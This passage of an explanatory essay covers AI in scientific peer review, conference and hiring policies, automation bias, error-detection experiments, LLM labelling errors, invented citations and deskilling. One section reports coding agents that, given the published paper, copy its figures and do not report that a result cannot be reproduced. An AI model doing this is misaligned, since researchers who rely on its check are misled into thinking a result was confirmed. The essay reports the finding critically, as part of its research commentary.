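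The acceptance rate would stay the same if ten strong papers replaced ten weak ones, so it can't show whether the conference chose better papers. To test that, researchers could plant known errors in some papers and count how many the reviewers found with and without AI feedback. The experiment showed that inexpensive AI comments can make some reviews clearer. The effect of these comments on the quality of the research is unknown, as is the effect of the feedback that Wang and colleagues emailed to authors.

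### AI as the reviewer

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard claim that language models can outperform human peer reviewers. According to Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, the AI reviews in their study did better on almost every measure, at far lower cost. But Musgrave thinks the study doesn't support its main claim, and got a generally critical report on it from Claude Opus 5.5. King and Worthington used both people and AI to compare the reviews. If AI judges tend to favour AI's work, the human verdicts should count for more.

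Musgrave also describes the concern that an editor could make a field's current standards very hard to change by writing them into a prompt and applying it to every submission. Because human reviewers are inconsistent, they occasionally let through a paper that most of the field would reject, whereas a single AI reviewer might turn down that kind of paper every time.

Conferences have struggled to enforce limits on AI reviewing. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had two policies in 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let them give a paper to a model but required them to assess the paper and write the review themselves. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* reports that the organisers hid markers in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the ban. They checked some 800 suspicious reviews by hand and rejected about 500 papers that those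 reviewers had submitted.

The penalty may discourage people from breaking an agreement, but argmin predicts that reviewers will look for the markers next time. It also argues that every extra duty gives overworked reviewers another reason to use AI. ICML received more than 33,000 submissions that year, so its reviewers would still have most of their work even if everyone followed the rules.

### New rules for a theory conference

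Editors can still reject the crudest AI papers quickly. In Hegemon's *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, a former associate editor of the journal *Security Studies* writes that submissions doubled or tripled. Many had little to do with the journal's subject. The editor-in-chief began rejecting 75% of papers before review, so the associate editors' workload grew only slightly.

Competent papers on unimportant questions are harder to deal with. The political scientist Andy Hall had Claude Code reproduce and extend one of Hall's old studies in about an hour. Hegemon predicts that papers produced this way will be sound but mostly dull, and concludes that reviewers will increasingly have to decide which questions are worth asking.

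STOC, the theory conference that now requires a video with each paper, has the same problem with mathematical proofs. Its committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The committee fears it will get too many papers to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and some speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

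The committee describes its rules for 2027 as experiments. The table lists the committee's reasons for them alongside the main objections. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised several of these objections in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026).

| Rule | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Each author may submit at most five papers | The committee can discuss each paper properly | It may hurt students whose adviser writes many papers |
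| Reviewers see the authors' names | Authors have to stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid | Reviewers may favour famous authors |
| Submissions are public | Authors have a reason to finish their papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality | Authors may hold papers back, or have AI complete them |
| An author explains the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes | At least one author has to understand it | Reviewers may mark down people who aren't native speakers of English |
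| Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it | AI can help to check proofs and earlier work | People may word their disclosures to make themselves look good |

STOC received about 800 papers for each of its two previous conferences. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or many more without new rules, and its public list shows 1,665. If three people read each paper and the 99 committee members shared the work equally, each member would be responsible for about 50 reviews. Members can ask outside reviewers to help, but those reviewers are busy too.

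The limit of five papers may have kept the total from rising further, since nobody knows how many would have been submitted without it. But it restricts only the most prolific authors, so it can't prevent an increase that comes from many newcomers submitting one paper each.

The video is a better response to the committee's worry about understanding. An author who can't explain why a proof works will probably struggle to talk about it for 20 minutes, and having to record a talk may deter people who would otherwise submit whatever an AI produces. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require an author to appear on screen and give the talk.

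Reviewers don't have to watch any of the 1,665 videos, which would take nearly 700 hours at 25 minutes each. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that it is still mainly judging the paper. Rejecting papers for poor talks could also bring back a disadvantage that AI had reduced for researchers who use it to write in English, because they have to speak without it. Reviewers could reduce these problems by using the video only when they suspect that the authors don't understand their own result.

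### What hiring committees should read

Universities face a similar problem when they choose researchers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty for hiring in the age of AI. Committees would consider at most three works a candidate produced since July 2026, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test the candidate's understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example by having the candidate explain them at a blackboard.

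The limit of three removes much of the reward for producing many papers with AI. It resembles Carl Bergstrom's suggestion that committees read only a candidate's five best papers. Fortnow asks why it took AI to make the field put quality first.

Committees also have fewer other ways to tell what a candidate can do. Theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who did most of the work. Disclosures of AI use will become less reliable once candidates know that committees judge them on these. Recommendation letters were always too positive, and many now also seem to be written by AI. Candidates would find it harder to fake their ability in a conversation at a blackboard.

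The proposal also has drawbacks. Three papers are a small sample, so one lucky or unlucky result can count for a great deal. Because the limit applies only to recent work, established researchers can still present a long list of earlier papers, while someone who started a doctorate in 2026 can't. Candidates who are nervous or speak English less well may understand more than they can show. Committees would also have to make time to read the papers. When Fortnow chaired a department and asked each applicant for a single paper, it wasn't clear that someone read every one.

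Fortnow also raises the possibility of using AI to read applications or conduct first interviews, as many companies do. AI would probably read every document more thoroughly than a tired committee, and might give more attention to applicants from little-known universities. But if AI judges favour AI-assisted writing, it could reward the candidates who relied on AI most. A department could check for this by having people assess a random sample of the applicants the AI rejected.

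A blackboard interview can't establish who had the idea, because a candidate might study an AI's proof until they could explain every step. That might satisfy a committee that mainly wants a good teacher or collaborator. A committee that also wants someone who can find new problems could ask the candidate what they would work on next, and why that problem matters more than the alternatives.

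## Whether researchers still check results and keep their skills

Author videos and blackboard interviews take place after the research is finished, when any mistake in the data or code is usually already in the paper. It therefore matters a lot whether researchers check AI's output while they can still change it. Scientists report spending a good deal of time checking, and they often ask ChatGPT to clarify or revise its answers, but neither habit shows how many errors they miss.

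### How a better tool can let more errors through

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's answers too readily, can affect even careful people. Suppose a researcher uses an AI tool to copy 1,000 results from published papers into a database, and checking each entry takes six minutes. The tool gets 100 entries wrong, so the researcher finds about one mistake an hour. That makes checking feel worthwhile, and the researcher checks 900 entries, catching 90 errors and leaving 10.

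A better version of the tool gets only 20 entries wrong, a fifth as many as before. The researcher now has to check for five hours, on average, to find one mistake. After several afternoons of finding almost nothing, the researcher stops at 300 entries, having caught six errors and left 14 in the database, more than were left with the earlier version.

errors left = entries × error rate × (1 − share checked)

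| Tool | Errors made | Share checked | Hours of checking | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| New version, same checking | 20 | 90% | 90 | 2 |
| New version, less checking | 20 | 30% | 30 | 14 |

With the new tool, the researcher could have checked as few as half the entries without making the database worse than before. Stopping at 300 entries saved 60 hours and left 12 extra errors, which was a good choice if each error takes less than five hours to correct later, but not if an error could mislead other laboratories for years. People can easily misjudge this tradeoff because they notice the hours they spend finding nothing but not the errors they miss.

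In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored less well than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when dependable instruments contradicted it. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that doctors can also dismiss correct warnings, so distrusting the machine isn't a remedy.

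Deadlines probably add to the pressure. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which teams used Claude, ChatGPT and other tools to produce an empirical paper. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Members also worked with AI in private sessions, which made it harder for them to understand one another's work.

### An experiment in finding other people's errors

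Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps researchers find mistakes in published social science. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from one article using its authors' data and code, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings. The organisers chose articles with errors that they had already found but not made public.

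Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves and had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance. An error counted as major if it could affect the article's claims, for example by changing the main variable.

| Result | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
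| Average minutes needed | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Teams that proposed two good tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams found less than half as many major errors as teams without AI, and they were no faster. After accounting for differences in the teams' makeup, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The difference in minor errors found could be due to chance.

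Automation bias could produce this result, but the experiment doesn't establish that it was the cause. Heavy users of ChatGPT tended to find more errors than light users, which is the opposite of what we would expect if relying on it made teams careless, though the difference could be due to chance. Teams working without AI in the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than any other group. ChatGPT had its own environment for running Python, so it may have been less useful to people working in Stata.

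Teams also missed an average of 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. On this measure, the difference between teams with and without AI was small enough to be due to chance. Matching unaided experts is therefore a low standard for AI-assisted checking.

Every participant became a co-author of the paper, whatever their team found. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led some teams to make less effort, and that people without AI may have tried harder because they felt more responsible for the result. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the figures are for AI as it was in 2024.

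### The same work with newer models

Agents have since become much better at reproducing results. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code reproduced every tested result for 78% of the papers, and OpenAI's Codex for 36%. The researchers had left out results that came out differently when they ran the code themselves, so an ordinary collection of papers would be harder to reproduce.

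*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to an update of Brodeur's experiment. Five coauthors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent running GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long as those with the agent, and five of them reached the three-hour limit, while no agent session did.

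After setup, the agent needed no human help in 19 of its 25 sessions. This is convenient, but it can encourage automation bias, because someone who has watched an agent succeed many times has little reason to read its code the next time. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers to compare with the results and did not test whether people noticed errors, so their study doesn't show whether newer models would have closed the gap in Brodeur's experiment.

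Access to a published result can also make agents worse at checking it. In ten of the 221 tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues set, nobody could have reproduced the result because data or code were missing. Claude Code and Codex both recognised all ten cases when they had only the data and code. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. A researcher who had delegated the check would then believe the agent had confirmed the result. Ten tasks is a small sample, but researchers could guard against the problem by withholding the paper until the agent has finished.

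AI can also search for errors that people miss. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a 2026 experiment that reused medical papers containing deliberate flaws from a 2008 study. The 607 reviewers in the original study caught 27% of the flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught 96%. The comparison is unfair to people, because nobody had told the reviewers to list every flaw, and many may have stopped once they had a good reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon similarly noted that a language model keeps searching. Even so, a reviewer who wants a list of common flaws in a medical trial would probably benefit from asking a model for one.

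Real errors in theoretical arguments have been harder for AI to find. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked several models to check four published papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model found a true error without substantial guidance. For one well-known paper, ChatGPT Pro, with guidance, constructed a counterexample that differed from the published correction. Toda concludes that a competent person with a leading model can outperform current peer review, but that the model can't yet do the job alone.

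Economists also have a lot of AI-written work to check. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 papers written by an automated system for evaluating policies. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals found grave errors in one in ten. The second check used different software and a human reviewer, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

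Pielke argues in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that checking published research now takes far less effort. His example is an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The audit listed 147 serious problems, but classed 94 of them as contested choices rather than defects, and concluded that none overturned a paper's core result. Zucman called it an "AI hit job". AI had made the criticisms easy to produce, but the auditors did not publish their code or data, so other economists would have to investigate the 147 claims largely from scratch to work out which were right.

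### When a language model supplies the data

Social scientists often need to label thousands of texts, for example by marking whether each speech is about the economy. If a language model does the labelling, its mistakes become part of the data, so the conclusion can be wrong even if every later calculation is correct.

Suppose 30% of the speeches by each of two parties are about the economy, and a model labels 2,000 speeches from each party. It correctly labels 90% of the economic speeches in both. But it also wrongly labels 5% of the first party's other speeches as economic, and 10% of the second party's, perhaps because the second party uses more business vocabulary. The model will count 610 economic speeches for the first party and 680 for the second. A standard test gives p ≈ 0.02, so the researcher reports a significant difference that doesn't exist, even though about 92% of the labels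 are right. Labelling more speeches would make the false result look more certain.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such mistakes change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using various prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the original human labels supported. The conclusion was wrong in about 31% of cases with the best models and half with the smallest. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones.

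A dishonest researcher could also have found a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reversed the direction of 68% of the real effects, by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. Readers would be unlikely to notice, because the paper would report only one reasonable-looking model and prompt.

An honest researcher can't avoid the problem by writing a better prompt. Rewording could change an individual conclusion, but prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of error. The kind of task mattered much more, with error rates from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. Results near the threshold for statistical significance were wrong most often, almost 70% of the time. Some of those errors are minor, since a change from p = 0.049 to p = 0.051 would count as one.

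Baumann and colleagues tested 21 safeguards. Using 100 human labels and no AI labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and AI labels without correction. Statistical methods that use human labels to correct for the model's mistakes reduced false positives to the intended rate, but could raise the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels, the conclusion was wrong about 20% of the time.

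They recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination they try. This makes it harder to search for a convenient answer, but it wouldn't have helped the researcher with the two parties, whose only model was biased. Models have improved since 2025 and may now make fewer labelling mistakes, but high accuracy isn't enough when the remaining mistakes affect one group more than another, as in that example.

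### References that do not exist

Checking whether a cited paper exists usually takes a minute or two, so references to papers that don't exist are a useful sign that nobody checked. They are little evidence of whether researchers do harder kinds of checking.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references could never be matched, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models became common. They estimated that by August 2025, AI had invented 1.91% of references on SSRN, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical journal articles on PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. Assuming the trends lasted until December, they estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

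Most of these references were spread across many papers whose other references were real. They were more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the references they considered invented were still in the journal versions. That figure could be somewhat too high if some of these references were real but obscure, since nobody would have had a reason to remove the real ones.

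A separate audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, looked only at biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references* gives the share of papers with at least one invented reference:

| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

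Both teams found a sharp rise from mid-2024, but their totals differ greatly. Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references in papers published since the start of 2023, according to NZ Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*. That is about one in 24,000 of the references it checked, while Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is about one in 370.

The teams' methods probably explain much of this gap. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identification number, which excluded 23% of them. A paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so many invented references may be in the part the audit left out. Zhao's method includes references without a number, but it could also count some real sources as invented because they are missing from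 the databases. The audit is better for following the trend than for estimating the total.

Low rates of invented references may not mean that most researchers check carefully, because nobody knows how many references AI suggested. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, language models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they produced. If AI had suggested a tenth of the references in biomedical papers and invented a fifth of those, 2% of all references would have been false before anyone checked. A published rate of 0.27% would mean that people had caught about 86% of the false ones. If AI had suggested fewer, people would have caught a smaller share.

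Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, says in Price (2026), *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers in 2026 Shows Fabricated References*, that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a bigger problem than invented references. Software can check whether a paper exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim. Researchers who use a reliable reference checker might read fewer of the papers they cite, because the checker has already confirmed that each one exists.

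Other errors may be increasing too. Qazinform reports that a team led by Stanford researchers used AI to look for mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures in papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The average number found rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. ChatGPT appeared only partway through that period, and papers may also have become longer or more complicated, so the increase isn't necessarily due to AI.

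### What programmers learned with an AI assistant

Checking an AI agent's work takes skill as well as effort. A researcher who has never learned to write a certain kind of analysis may read all of the agent's code and still miss a mistake in it.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin recruited 52 software developers for their study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Most were early in their careers, and all knew Python but had not used Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several jobs at once. The researchers gave everyone short programming tasks with Trio and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on this work.

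Developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. They finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which is worrying because people need to find faults in the code when AI writes it.

The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code, or kept asking it to fix errors until the program worked, generally scored below 40%. Three other approaches went with scores of 65% or more:

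- asking only about concepts and writing the code themselves;
- requesting an explanation along with the code;
- having the assistant write the code, then asking questions until they understood it.

Only a few people used each approach, and they chose it themselves. Developers who wanted to understand Trio may have asked better questions, and they might have scored well without AI too. Testing whether the approach makes the difference would require assigning some people to ask for explanations and others to ask only for code.

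The results are probably most relevant to doctoral students learning a new method, because they also have to finish a task while learning a skill. But a quiz taken minutes later doesn't measure what people remember after a month. Researchers also have many chances to return to a method in real projects, though an agent that does the whole task may give them even less practice than Shen and Tamkin's assistant did. Forgetting a library's commands may not matter if AI can always supply them, but it is more serious if a student can't tell that a program has dropped the wrong patients.

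### Doctors' detection rates after using AI

Experienced people could lose their skills, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen.

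The researchers compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before AI was introduced (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

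If the doctors had come to rely on AI to point out growths, they might have searched less carefully without it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation, other changes over time or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall.

The mix of patients would have had to change a great deal to explain the whole drop in detection. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients. For the overall rate to fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with no loss of skill, the share of high-risk patients would have to drop from 42% to 12%. The association between AI and lower detection also remained after the researchers accounted for other measured factors. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* says that the patients and procedures in the later period should have favoured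 higher detection. Unmeasured changes, such as heavier workloads, could still have contributed.

The closest parallel in research is work that depends on a trained eye, such as looking for abnormal cells under a microscope. The study is much weaker evidence about skills such as designing an experiment or weighing two theories, which people practise less often and in more varied ways. A scientist may also have AI available nearly all the time, but a lower unaided score still matters if the scientist needs the same skill to notice what the AI has missed.

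A laboratory could test for this by having its members examine a few hundred images without AI every six months, including some that an expert panel had already labelled. It would need to compare them with a similar group that doesn't use AI. It should also measure how well its members catch the AI's mistakes when the AI labels the images first. Their unaided accuracy could fall even while they found more abnormal cells with AI than before. If they also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, the laboratory could have them label some images themselves before seeing the AI's answer.
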